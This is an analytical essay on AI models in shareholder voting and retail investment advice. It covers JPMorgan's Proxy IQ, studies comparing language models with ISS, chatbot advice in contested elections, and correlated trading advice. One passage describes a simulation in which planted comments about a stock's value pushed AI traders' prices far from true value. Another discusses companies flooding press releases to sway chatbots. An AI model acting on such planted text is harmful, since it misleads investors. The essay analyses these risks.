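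Suppose index funds hold 25% of the votes at a company and pass all of them through to savers. Savers with 60% of those votes ask the same model for advice, and it recommends the same policy for 80% of their votes. If they follow the advice, it determines 12% of the company's votes (0.25 × 0.60 × 0.80). That is slightly more than Vanguard cast at the average S&P 500 company in 2017. Legally, thousands of savers would each have made their own choice, but the votes would be about as concentrated as when Vanguard decided them.

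Today the effect would be tiny, because investors with only about 4% of the eligible money take part in Vanguard's program. The menu also limits a model to influencing which policy investors choose, not how that policy applies to a particular merger. A model that recommended the board's policy to everyone would help executives, and one that recommended Glass Lewis would leave the individual decisions to Glass Lewis.

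Retirement plans could concentrate votes sooner. Nearly 80 employers and other plan sponsors take part in Investor Choice, and their plans have more than one million members, or at least 12,500 per sponsor on average. If a benefits manager asks a model which voting policy to pick, its answer may determine the votes of thousands of members who didn't consult it themselves.

A model would have much more power if savers could let it decide each proposal separately. Vanguard voted on 35,871 proposals at US companies in 2025, far more than any saver could read. An AI agent could read them all, which would remove most of the effort that keeps participation low. An agent that learned a saver's views on executive pay or mergers, and voted accordingly, might represent that saver better than a stewardship team that has never heard from them.

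Whether power spread out would depend on how much the agents' votes differed between users. In Vanguard's figures, 38% of investors under 30 chose the Glass Lewis policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. If this gap nearly vanished after most savers began taking advice from the same model, the model's default answer would be a more likely explanation than sudden agreement between the generations.

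## JPMorgan's Proxy IQ and votes prepared by AI

Fund managers were buying the same voting advice from two companies, ISS and Glass Lewis, long before AI models could provide it. These companies research shareholder meetings, recommend how to vote and, for many clients, also submit the votes. They don't need to own shares to do this, which makes them the closest precedent for a model provider that influences votes without investing.

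In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), the SEC official who oversees investment management, blames regulators for part of the two firms' influence. In 1988 the Labor Department told pension managers that voting shares was part of their duty to savers, and the SEC built on that position in a 2003 rule. Managers came to believe they had to vote on everything, and buying recommendations was the cheapest way to do it. The SEC also indicated, in letters it has since withdrawn, that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to a proxy adviser.

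### The influence of ISS and Glass Lewis

The best-known estimate of this influence comes from a 2016 study by Malenko and Shen. ISS looked more closely at executive pay when a company's stock returns fell below a cutoff, so Malenko and Shen compared companies just above and just below the cutoff. A negative ISS recommendation reduced support for the pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

Even an effect that large may not change the result. If a pay plan would have won 93% of the votes, ISS's opposition would cut that to 68%, and the plan would still pass. Proxy advisers can therefore be powerful, as critics say, even though management nearly always wins, as defenders point out.

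In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump sided with the critics and accused the two firms, which have more than 90% of the market, of using their power to advance "radical politically-motivated agendas." He told federal agencies to increase oversight and to investigate possible antitrust violations and deceptive practices, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. The order also described proxy advisers as a means for fund managers to coordinate their votes. The same complaint would apply to an AI model that many managers shared.

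Morningstar replies that asset managers' voting records show otherwise. Its review of 50 large US managers, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that average support for management's resolutions rose by one percentage point between 2023 and 2025. But frequent support for routine resolutions doesn't show whether asset managers follow proxy advisers.

The Justice Department added to the pressure in August 2026 by withdrawing a 1987 letter in which it had said it would not take action against ISS. It raised "significant competition concerns," according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. Glass Lewis plans to stop giving all its clients the same recommendation. In September it merged with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*). Glass Lewis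 and Clarity AI (2026) promise a platform that uses AI to connect investment decisions with stewardship. A manager could then get advice from one supplier on which shares to hold and how to vote them.

### What JPMorgan changed

In January 2026, news outlets reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would use an internal AI system called Proxy IQ instead of outside proxy advisers for votes at US companies. Torrenzano (2026) wrote in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that JPMorgan had "severed all ties" with ISS and Glass Lewis and would rely solely on the new system. JPMorgan's own documents describe a narrower change.

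According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), its investment teams had already stopped seeing proxy advisers' recommendations in the 2025 season. On April 1, 2026, they also stopped using the advisers' research and data on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or a regulation requires JPMorgan to delegate the vote. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) add that outside services still process its votes at every company and decide some index fund votes, including all votes for one group of index strategies. For companies outside the US, staff may still read third-party research.

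JPMorgan uses its AI system, Proxy IQ, to assess filings, collect data and summarize research for more than 3,000 US annual meetings. It voted at 10,182 meetings worldwide in 2025, so the system would cover about 30% of the meetings in a similar year. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Proxy IQ also gives portfolio managers recommendations. JPMorgan's description mentions only research and analysis. The difference may matter little, since a summary that omits a director's poor attendance could decide the vote just as a recommendation could.

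People still make the voting decisions, at least formally. JPMorgan's guidelines fix many votes in advance, and staff must record their reasons for departing from the guidelines. Staff judge executive pay, mergers and contested board elections case by case. An administrator decides which of these go to portfolio managers and which JPMorgan can settle from its experience with similar votes.

Each portfolio team may also vote its clients' shares differently from other teams. In 2025, some of JPMorgan's managers supported Goldman Sachs's pay package because they worried that its chief operating officer might leave, while others opposed it because a large award to the chief executive did not depend on performance. Such splits were rare, occurring on 2.2% of the proposals JPMorgan voted on that year (2,198 of 100,672). This supports the usual practice in common ownership research of treating a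 fund manager as a single shareholder, although on many proposals a split may have been impossible because only one team held the stock.

JPMorgan does not appear to have published any results from Proxy IQ's first season. When it does, they can be compared with those from 2025, when JPMorgan had 31 stewardship specialists and opposed management on 10.5% of proposals. A sharp fall in split votes could mean that portfolio managers who used to disagree are now relying on the same summary.

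There is little public evidence that other large managers use AI in this way. Braswell and colleagues expect more investors to build their own systems. Index managers now have a cheaper option. According to Almazora, the SEC's December guidance lets them agree with clients not to vote at all.

### A language model with ISS's guidelines

Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested whether an AI model could do a proxy adviser's job. They ran Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, on 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 through 2021. For each proposal, they gave the model the shareholder's case and management's reply and had it output "For" or "Against." Its output matched ISS's recommendation 71.7% of the time. When they added the relevant ISS guideline, which they could do for 4,566 proposals, the match rose to 75.0%.

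Answering "For" on every proposal that had an applicable guideline would have matched ISS more often than the model did. ISS supported 74.1% of all the proposals and generally opposed the 619 that had no such guideline, so it must have supported at least 77% of the rest.

The model was especially poor at identifying proposals that ISS would reject. Without the guidelines, it opposed only 280, or 21%, of the roughly 1,340 proposals that ISS opposed in the full sample. Its match with ISS also fell from 75.0% to 72.2% when Lee and Souther told it that it was a fund manager instead of an analyst at a proxy adviser.

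However, matching ISS may be the wrong goal, because ISS sometimes contradicted its own guidelines. Those guidelines have also become less definite, as the share calling for case-by-case judgment rose from about 15% in 2010 to nearly 45% in 2021. Lee and Souther found that the model's support for a proposal predicted higher support from shareholders, even after they accounted for ISS's recommendation.

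At companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, ISS was more likely to side with management on proposals that its own guidelines, as the model applied them, favored. The consultants may have influenced ISS, but companies that hire them probably lobby in other ways too, and Lee and Souther don't claim to have shown the cause.

The model's support for environmental and social proposals also predicted more harmful incidents at the company in the following year. Hindsight may explain some of this, because Meta released the model in December 2024 and its training data could include news about those incidents. Lee and Souther told the model to use only information from before each vote, but that instruction could not remove what it had already learned.

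### Returns after close votes

A vote can match ISS's recommendation without being good for shareholders. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, therefore built a system to predict which voting result would raise a company's stock price. It combines three statistical learning methods rather than using a chatbot, and it draws on data about the proposal and the company, such as profits, debt and governance ratings.

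For each proposal, the system predicts the stock's return if the proposal passes and its return if the proposal fails. If it predicts a gain of 0.4% after a pass and a loss of 0.3% after a failure, it recommends voting for the proposal. Bakker and colleagues trained it on earlier votes and tested it on votes from 2020 through 2024. They measured each stock's return over the three days around the meeting, adjusted for the market and other common influences.

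They used only close votes, for two reasons. First, when everyone expects a proposal to win 90% of the votes, the stock price already reflects the result before the meeting. Second, a company where a proposal got 50.5% should, on average, resemble one where a similar proposal got 49.5%, so a difference in their returns is more likely to come from the result of the vote than from differences between the companies.

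Returns averaged about 1 percentage point higher when the vote's result matched the system's recommendation than when it didn't. The gap was largest, at 1.5 points, for votes within 2.5 points of a majority. There was no such gap for recommendations from ISS or Glass Lewis.

This evidence is promising but calls for caution. The comparison is most convincing for votes right next to the majority line, and in the widest sample, which includes proposals with 30% to 70% support, the system's advantage over ISS was no longer statistically significant. Bakker and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a positive result to count as significant. Among the closest votes, where the system predicted the largest effects, the gap in returns grew to 13 percentage points over 180 trading days, which seems too large to be the effect of a single vote. Most votes are not close, and the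 study can't show whether the system would help with those.

Its recommendations would also be a drastic change. Shareholders backed 87% of management's proposals in the close-vote sample, while the system supported only 23%.

The results matched ISS's recommendations in only 28% of these votes, but this doesn't mean that ISS has little influence. The pay plan whose support falls from 93% to 68% would be in the sample only because ISS opposed it, yet it would pass and count as a vote that went against ISS.

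The system searches for the result that raises the value of the company holding the vote, which corresponds to placing zero weight on rivals' profits. A manager who wanted to protect a whole portfolio could train the same kind of system on the combined returns of the company and its competitors. That system's recommendations might look just as neutral to recipients.

### Four chatbots on contested elections

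Smaller investors are unlikely to build their own systems, and many may ask a chatbot how to vote. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati tested what would happen if they did. All three work for Kekst CNC, a communications firm that advises companies in fights with activist investors and so benefits if companies worry about chatbots' advice.

They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in contested board elections from 2023 through 2025. The chatbots backed the company much less often than proxy advisers did:

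| Source | Support for the company |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 23% |
| Average of the four chatbots | 37% |
| Perplexity | 41% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% |
| ISS | 56% |
| Actual results | 59% |

Perplexity favored companies the most, so if 37% is a simple average, ChatGPT and Claude must both have been at about 40% or 41%. Three of the four chatbots, all except Gemini, were therefore very close overall. But when Estin and colleagues repeated the same question at different times and from different places, a given chatbot changed its vote at least once in 38% of contests.

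Nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited were press releases, either the originals or copies on automated websites. Leading news outlets made up only 6%. The chatbots almost never cited the long slide presentations that companies and activists prepare for ISS and Glass Lewis.

The most common reason in the chatbots' answers, appearing in well over half of them, was that ISS or Glass Lewis had recommended the same vote. An investor who replaces a proxy adviser with a chatbot may therefore still be following the adviser, without paying for its research. If too many investors did this, proxy advisers could lose the income that funds the research.

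The chatbots were tested after these contests had ended, so news about the results may have affected their advice, and some campaign websites had gone offline. A test during a live contest, with the same sources available to each chatbot, would be more informative.

### An AI representative for each saver

A chatbot that gives everyone similar advice would concentrate votes. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose using AI to disperse them. A language model would represent each saver in a fund. It would learn the saver's views from questions, interviews and past choices, then predict how the saver would vote on each proposal. Two of the researchers, Bakker and Demir, also worked on the study of close votes.

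The fund would add up the predictions in proportion to each saver's money:

support = sum over savers of (saver's share of the fund × probability that the saver would vote for the proposal)

Suppose Ana owns 40% of a small fund, Ben 35% and Carla 25%. Their representatives estimate a 90% chance that Ana would support a proposal, 45% for Ben and 40% for Carla. Weighting these chances by ownership gives estimated support of 0.36 + 0.158 + 0.10, or about 62%. If the fund instead rounds each prediction to a yes or a no, only Ana counts as a yes and support is 40%. Fulay and colleagues allow either method, but here the two methods produce opposite majorities.

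Savers would receive a notice explaining each vote and could correct their representative when it misunderstood them. This would suit someone who supports climate proposals in general but not in their own industry, a view that no fixed menu of voting policies can capture.

Fulay and colleagues would eventually like the representatives to predict how savers would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. That goal is harder to defend than predicting savers' current opinions, which savers can check by answering the question themselves. Nobody can check what a saver would have thought after a month of study, so the model's own opinion could replace the saver's without the saver or the fund noticing.

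Nobody appears to have tested the proposal with a real fund. Fulay and colleagues suggest first predicting how savers would vote on existing proposals, then running pilots with fund managers. They warn that models may represent some groups less accurately than others, and that the representatives' votes could converge. A good pilot would therefore measure how much the votes differ between savers, as well as how often savers approve of them.

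### Press releases, repeated errors and missing records

Companies already tailor their arguments to ISS and Glass Lewis. Estin and colleagues now advise them to write for language models too, and suggest studying whether a company should "flood the zone" with more press releases during a contest. A company could also test 200 drafts of its argument on a public chatbot overnight and publish the one that wins the most support, which it can't do with an ISS analyst. An internal system that reads only official filings would be harder to influence this way, although companies write those filings too.

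Sharing a model also makes it more likely that many votes will be wrong at once. Suppose ten managers each cast 3% of the votes on a merger, and each has a 5% chance of misreading the terms. If their errors are independent, more than 9% of the votes will be wrong in only about one merger in 1,000. If all ten rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes, 30% of the votes will be wrong in one merger in 20. The average number of wrong votes is the same in both cases, but shared mistakes are much more likely to decide a merger.

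The same error can also recur across companies. If JPMorgan's system misread one kind of pay clause that appeared in 2% of filings, it could mislead staff about votes at roughly 60 of the 3,000 US meetings. One person might make the same mistake, but 31 specialists and the portfolio managers would be less likely to all make it.

Legal responsibility for votes prepared by AI is clear but may be hard to establish in practice. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has said that managers remain responsible for their clients' votes. To judge whether a manager took enough care, a client or regulator would need to know what the AI system told the people who voted. JPMorgan's guidelines require it to keep documents created by its personnel that were material to a voting decision. An AI summary might not count as created by personnel, although JPMorgan may keep such summaries anyway.

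Those records matter because asking the model again later may give a different answer, as it did in many of Kekst CNC's contests. Lee and Souther avoided this problem by running a fixed version of Llama on their own computers and turning off random variation, so the same question always produced the same answer. A manager could do the same, or at least save the model's version, instructions and answer for every contested vote.

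### When the model's developer has an interest in the vote

ISS and Glass Lewis have a conflict of interest that model providers could share. Both sell consulting to companies whose ballots they also assess, and neither discloses who these clients are. Lee and Souther cite a study by Li, which found that ISS became more critical of a company's management after Glass Lewis, which sold no consulting at the time, began covering that company. Competition from an adviser without the same conflict seems to have made ISS stricter.

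A model provider could have an interest in a vote without selling consulting. Gemini belongs to Alphabet and Llama to Meta, and shareholders vote at both companies. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Alphabet and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic, which makes Claude. Suppose a fund manager buys a model from one of these providers and asks it about three votes:

| Model and vote | Why the provider might care |
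|---|---|
| Gemini, on a challenge to Alphabet's directors | The vote could replace the people who run the provider |
| ChatGPT, on a challenge to Microsoft's directors | New directors might change Microsoft's support for OpenAI |
| Gemini, on a merger that would strengthen Microsoft | The merger would help a competitor |

Apparently no one has published a test of whether models favor their developers in such votes. A model could be biased without anyone ordering it, for example if its developer trained it to be careful about criticizing the company, or if its training data included many of the company's own press releases. Researchers could look for bias by giving several providers' models the same proposal, then changing the company's name and checking whether the advice changes.

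Biased advice to large fund managers could decide a close contest at Microsoft or Amazon, where each share has one vote. It would matter less at Alphabet and Meta, because their founders hold special shares that give them most of the votes, so outside shareholders can rarely defeat them.

No US rule appears to address this conflict directly. Under the Investment Advisers Act, a manager must have procedures for material conflicts between its own interests and those of its clients. The provider's interest in a vote is not the manager's own, so the manager might not have to treat it as a conflict.

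JPMorgan's guidelines come closer, because their list of possible conflicts includes a vote at a "critical vendor" whose management might resent JPMorgan's opposition. If JPMorgan depended on Alphabet's Gemini, that could cover a vote at Alphabet. But the concern is that JPMorgan's staff would avoid opposing an important supplier, not that the supplier's software would give biased advice. The list, which is not exhaustive, doesn't mention votes at companies that invest in or compete with a vendor.

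The remedies in the guidelines also assume that the conflict lies with people. Removing an employee from the decision does nothing about a biased model. Following a rule that JPMorgan set in advance would work for routine votes, but not for mergers or contested elections. Handing the vote to an independent firm would work only if that firm used a different model. (JPMorgan has not named the model behind Proxy IQ in its description of the system, so outsiders cannot tell which companies this would affect.)

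The December 2025 order may lead to stricter duties for proxy advisers. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) discusses whether advisers will become fiduciaries under pension law, which would require them to put savers' interests first. Whether that duty would apply to a model provider is uncertain. A provider that sold a voting service to pension funds would resemble a proxy adviser, while one that sold a general-purpose model could argue that its customer gives the advice.

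Managers could act without waiting for a rule. They could bar a model from advising on votes at its developer, the developer's main investors and its closest rivals, and use people or a competing model instead. If that covered 15 companies, it would affect only 0.5% of the 3,000 US meetings that JPMorgan's system handles. Those 15 would include several of the world's most valuable companies, so the exclusion would protect far more than 0.5% of savers' money.

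## Investment advice from the same few models

Savers who never vote their shares can still let an AI model decide which companies they own. If millions of savers ask the same few models, their accounts could buy and sell together, as though one investor ran them all. The size of this effect depends on how many people act on the advice and how much the advice varies from person to person.

In a 2025 survey, more than half of Americans said they had asked AI for financial advice, while about 40% have worked with a human adviser (Blumberg, 2026). Far fewer people use AI to choose investments. In a survey of 11,000 individual investors worldwide by the trading platform eToro, 13% used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini to select stocks, and about half said they would consider using them for portfolio decisions, according to Slashdot's *Experts Urge Caution About Using ChatGPT To Pick Stocks*. *Biased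 echoes*, by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, cites a British finding that 22% of private investors with more than £10,000 invested had used ChatGPT for financial advice.

The economist Taha Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that researchers know very little about whether people who ask AI models for investment advice act on it. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports some experimental evidence that they do. In the experiment, 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot, a search engine or no help. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it.

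### One model and a thousand clients

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, measured how much one model's advice varies between clients. They invented 1,000 clients and had four OpenAI models build each of them a portfolio from a menu of 20 products. They then compared every pair of portfolios:

similarity = sum of the smaller holdings in each product ÷ sum of the larger holdings in each product

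Two identical portfolios score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the score is (40 + 40)/(60 + 60), or 0.67.

The average score ranged from 0.26 for GPT-4o to 0.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini, so two typical clients had roughly 41% to 55% of their money in the same products. When the models had to search the web first, the overlap rose to about 60% for all three GPT-5.4 models. Ross and Lo think the searches led the models to recommend the same current products.

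An overlap of 60% is well short of identical advice, but real clients might get more similar portfolios than those in the study. Ross and Lo varied age, income and savings independently, while in real life they tend to go together. Most of the models also relied heavily on the client's stated risk tolerance, which accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the advice. Income had little influence.

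AI investment advice seems to vary little between countries. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed one portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice depended on which model the household used but was nearly the same in every country, although the models' explanations mentioned local circumstances.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) examined those differences between models more closely. It gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 client profiles, five times each, and a choice of portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. Each model picked the same portfolio all five times for 83% to 92% of clients. All three models agreed on 72.9% of clients, but two of them agreed much more often:

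| Models | Clients who got the same recommendation |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.2% |
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% |

Claude recommended the middle portfolio to about half of the clients, while GPT and Gemini each recommended it to about a third. Even GPT and Gemini could differ sharply on a borderline case. For a single 45-year-old man with a high income, moderate risk tolerance and 30 years to invest, the estimated chance of being recommended the riskiest portfolio was 4% with GPT, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini.

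With three portfolios to choose from, GPT and Gemini would have matched only about 37% of the time if they had chosen independently, given how often each model picked each portfolio. For most clients, switching between these two models would not change the recommended portfolio.

### Different portfolios, same trades

Stock prices respond to buying and selling, so models that recommend different portfolios can still push prices in the same direction. Suppose one model recommends holding 60% of a portfolio in stocks and another recommends 80%. If both recommend cutting that share by 10 percentage points after the same bad news, clients who follow the advice will sell at the same time, even though their portfolios still differ.

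In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented market scenarios to trade in. The scenarios differed in the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the gap explained and measured how closely the rest matched the other models' trades.

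Pairs of more capable models traded more alike. A pair's average score on a general benchmark and whether both models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation, depending on the benchmark. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself.

Three limitations weaken this result. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes some of the random variation that would make real accounts differ from one another. And not all the trades they compared are mistakes, since responding to a price trend or to analysts' views can be sensible.

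Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, used live recommendations instead of invented scenarios. From February to November 2026, Zhang's trading system collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. In calm markets, when all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97.0% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so Zhang calculated that the three models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent ones.

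That calculation overstates how alike the models are. Zhang left out any case where a model recommended holding the stock, and three models that all recommend buying are bound to be right or wrong together. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls, and Claude in only 1.8%.

The models also kept recommending buying after the market had fallen over the previous month, when 95.6% of the three-way calls were unanimous buys. If many investors had followed this advice, their purchases would have cushioned the fall. Correlated advice can therefore counter a panic, at least when the models share a tendency to buy.

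### A million accounts with the same mistake

Correlation matters more as the number of accounts grows. Suppose each account makes an error, which is the dollar amount by which it buys too much or too little of a stock compared with what it would buy if it knew the stock's true value. Let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of one account's error and *r* the correlation between any two accounts' errors. For N accounts,

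variance of the total error = Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

variance of the average error = σ² × [(1 − r)/N + r]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as accounts join, because independent mistakes cancel out. The second term, *r*, stays the same however many accounts there are. If σ is $1,000, the typical errors are:

| Accounts | Total error, r = 0 | Per account, r = 0 | Total error, r = 0.5 | Per account, r = 0.5 |
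|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $100 | $71,100 | $711 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 | $7.07 million | $707 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 | $707 million | $707 |

If accounts' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, a million accounts cancel them out no better than two independent accounts would. Ross and colleagues' results imply a correlation *r* of about 0.48, because the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for the average of any number of models. But their figure describes different models. Two clients of the same model could be more alike because they share its mistakes, or less alike because they have different goals.

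Zero correlation is also an unrealistic baseline, because human investors read the same news and copy one another. If the correlation between people's errors is already 0.3, raising it to 0.5 would increase the typical total error by about 29%, not by a factor of 700. But AI advice can have a large effect even if only a minority of accounts follow it. If 100,000 of the million accounts follow AI advice with a correlation of 0.5 and the rest are independent, the typical total error is still about $71 million, compared with $1 million if all were independent.

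Whether correlated trading does harm depends on whether the models are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. They then showed every AI trader eight comments per round claiming the estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than in the market with only random traders.

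The comments told the models to trade on a lower estimate, and nothing else the models read contradicted them, so the test is closer to a successful attack than to an ordinary day of bad news. It still shows that one false story could make many accounts trade at once, even if they used models from different companies.

Spreading clients among more AI providers may not do much to prevent them from all selling at once. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models this risk among wealth management clients who rely on AI. In the model, mixing providers did not reduce total selling, but making the clients' automated rules less synchronized did. For example, if every account sells when the market has fallen 10%, the sales coincide no matter which company's model set the rule. Varying the thresholds between 5% and 15% would spread out the sales.

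### Trading alike without copying

Economists say investors who trade alike are herding only if they ignore their private information and copy what others have done. In the Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals.

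In the experiment, a stock starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In a second version, there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the stock's value. Traders with a signal know whether it has, but the dealer who sets the price doesn't. The price therefore adjusts slowly, and these traders can sometimes profit by following earlier trades.

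Hansen and Lee used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The full results, which Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June, include a test in which they told the models to maximize profit and explained how:

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Models | Models told how to maximize profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, first version | 45.7% | 61.0% | Not shown |
| Herded, first version | 4.9% | 0% | Not shown |
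| Followed their own signal, second version | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded, second version | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The models avoided herding partly because they made a mistake. In one round of the second version, the price had reached 62 after four purchases and one sale. Given those trades, the stock's expected value was 83 even for a trader with a bad signal, so buying was the right choice. Claude 3.7 ignored the earlier trades, valued the stock at 30 and chose to sell. An investment firm would probably correct a mistake like that, and its models would then herd more.

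The models were also less logical than their scores suggest. When Hansen and Lee used green for a good signal and red for a bad one, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When the colors were reversed, that fell to 50.8%, and the models traded against both signals in a quarter of decisions.

Every trader in the experiment gets a separate signal, which is the main reason the results can't rule out the danger from shared advice. If each signal is right 70% of the time and a thousand traders each follow their own, about 700 of them will be right. If they all follow a signal from one model, they will all be right 70% of the time and all be wrong the other 30%, even though none of them has copied another. Hansen and Lee make the same distinction and leave the risk from many investors using similar models to other research.

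Models can also pass on the views of human analysts. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models company reports and compared the models' ratings with the analysts'. When the reports included the analyst's rating, many models matched it more than 90% of the time on average. Without it, commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude still matched the analysts at rates from the mid-80s to the low 90s in percentage terms. This may only mean that the models and the analysts reached the same reasonable conclusions, but the higher agreement when the rating was included suggests that models copy it.

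The evidence from real markets is thin and mixed. Chen, Sialm and Xu found in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2026) that the returns of AI-driven hedge funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds. These funds held only about 1.2% to 1.4% of US hedge fund assets from 2022 through 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). Unlike households that ask a chatbot about their savings, they also have a reason to avoid one another's strategies, because a trade that everyone makes stops being profitable.

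On the other side, Zhang cites a study that found orders became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch when a company's value was hard to judge. Investors who rely on the same models could produce that pattern. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, found no study that had applied standard measures of market-wide herding to live trading by AI agents.

### Nvidia, Apple and the index fund

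Shared advice would move particular prices most if the models favored the same stocks, and several studies have found that they do. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily stock recommendations from several models for *AI Managed Household Portfolios*. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. Gemini's portfolios held a median of 4.5 stocks, according to a summary of the research, also titled *AI managed household portfolios*.

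Media attention seemed to drive most of these choices. The companies the models picked had received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. The portfolios did not earn statistically significant extra returns once Carlin and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of stocks in them.

A tilt of this size would matter if enough people followed it. Suppose Nvidia makes up 8% of an index fund, and a million savers each move $10,000 from that fund to a portfolio with 19% in Nvidia. Together they buy an extra $1.1 billion of Nvidia stock. If the price rises and journalists write about it, the models may recommend Nvidia even more. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, warn of a similar feedback loop.

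Zhi and colleagues tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of its recommended stock investment in Apple, and Microsoft was among the top three stocks for all seven models. The models had less in common beyond these two stocks, and the overlap between any two models' lists of stocks never exceeded 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their main measure of bias is less convincing. It treats equal recommendations for every product as unbiased, but even an ordinary index fund holds far more Microsoft than shares of a small company. Instructing the models to be fair or to think step by step lowered their scores, which were about 0.94, by an average of only 0.02.

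Winder and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. The University of St. Gallen's *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks* reports that about 93% of the recommended investments were in US stocks, compared with 59% for a global fund. The recommendations also leaned toward technology and consumer companies, stocks that had recently traded heavily, and funds with higher fees. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

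Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2 gave much better advice. They had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for spending and investing advice, then simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers for life. More than 99% would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly everyone over 30 would have substantial savings. Individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency would make up only a small percentage of their portfolios. For most of the people surveyed, this would be an improvement on what they do now.

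Much of the difference from Carlin and colleagues' results probably comes from the kind of question asked. Models suggest famous technology companies when asked for stocks, and an index fund when asked what to do with savings. Newer models may also give better advice, but the Nvidia-heavy portfolios came from recent models too.

The advice that Choukhmane and colleagues studied still had shared weaknesses. Simulated savers ended up with about 5% more wealth at retirement when the requests came from men, or from people who knew more about finance. About two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended stock holdings arose because men and women wrote different requests. The rest arose because the model answered the same request differently when it was labeled "man" or "woman."

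Changing providers would not remove that bias. In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson tested 33 models from five companies, changing only the word for the investor's gender in the request. On average, the models recommended that women hold 1.8 percentage points less in stock funds than men, and the gap persisted across companies and model generations.

GPT-5.2 also tended to let portfolios drift with the market instead of recommending that savers return to their original mix. Suppose a saver has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the stocks rise by 20%. To return to 60% in stocks, the saver would have to sell $4,800 of them. If millions of people who used to rebalance followed GPT-5.2's advice, fewer investors would sell stocks in booms and buy them in slumps.

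### A shared portfolio is not a shared objective

If a model recommends index funds, it directly increases common ownership, and the fund managers, not the model, get the votes. Zhi and colleagues found that models consistently favored Vanguard's mutual funds. Chatbots could therefore help the Big Three grow without managing any money themselves.

Recommendations for individual stocks can instead strengthen competition. A saver who owns Nvidia but not its rival AMD gains when Nvidia takes AMD's customers. A million portfolios like that would make demand for Nvidia stock more volatile, but they would also give Nvidia more shareholders who want it to compete hard.

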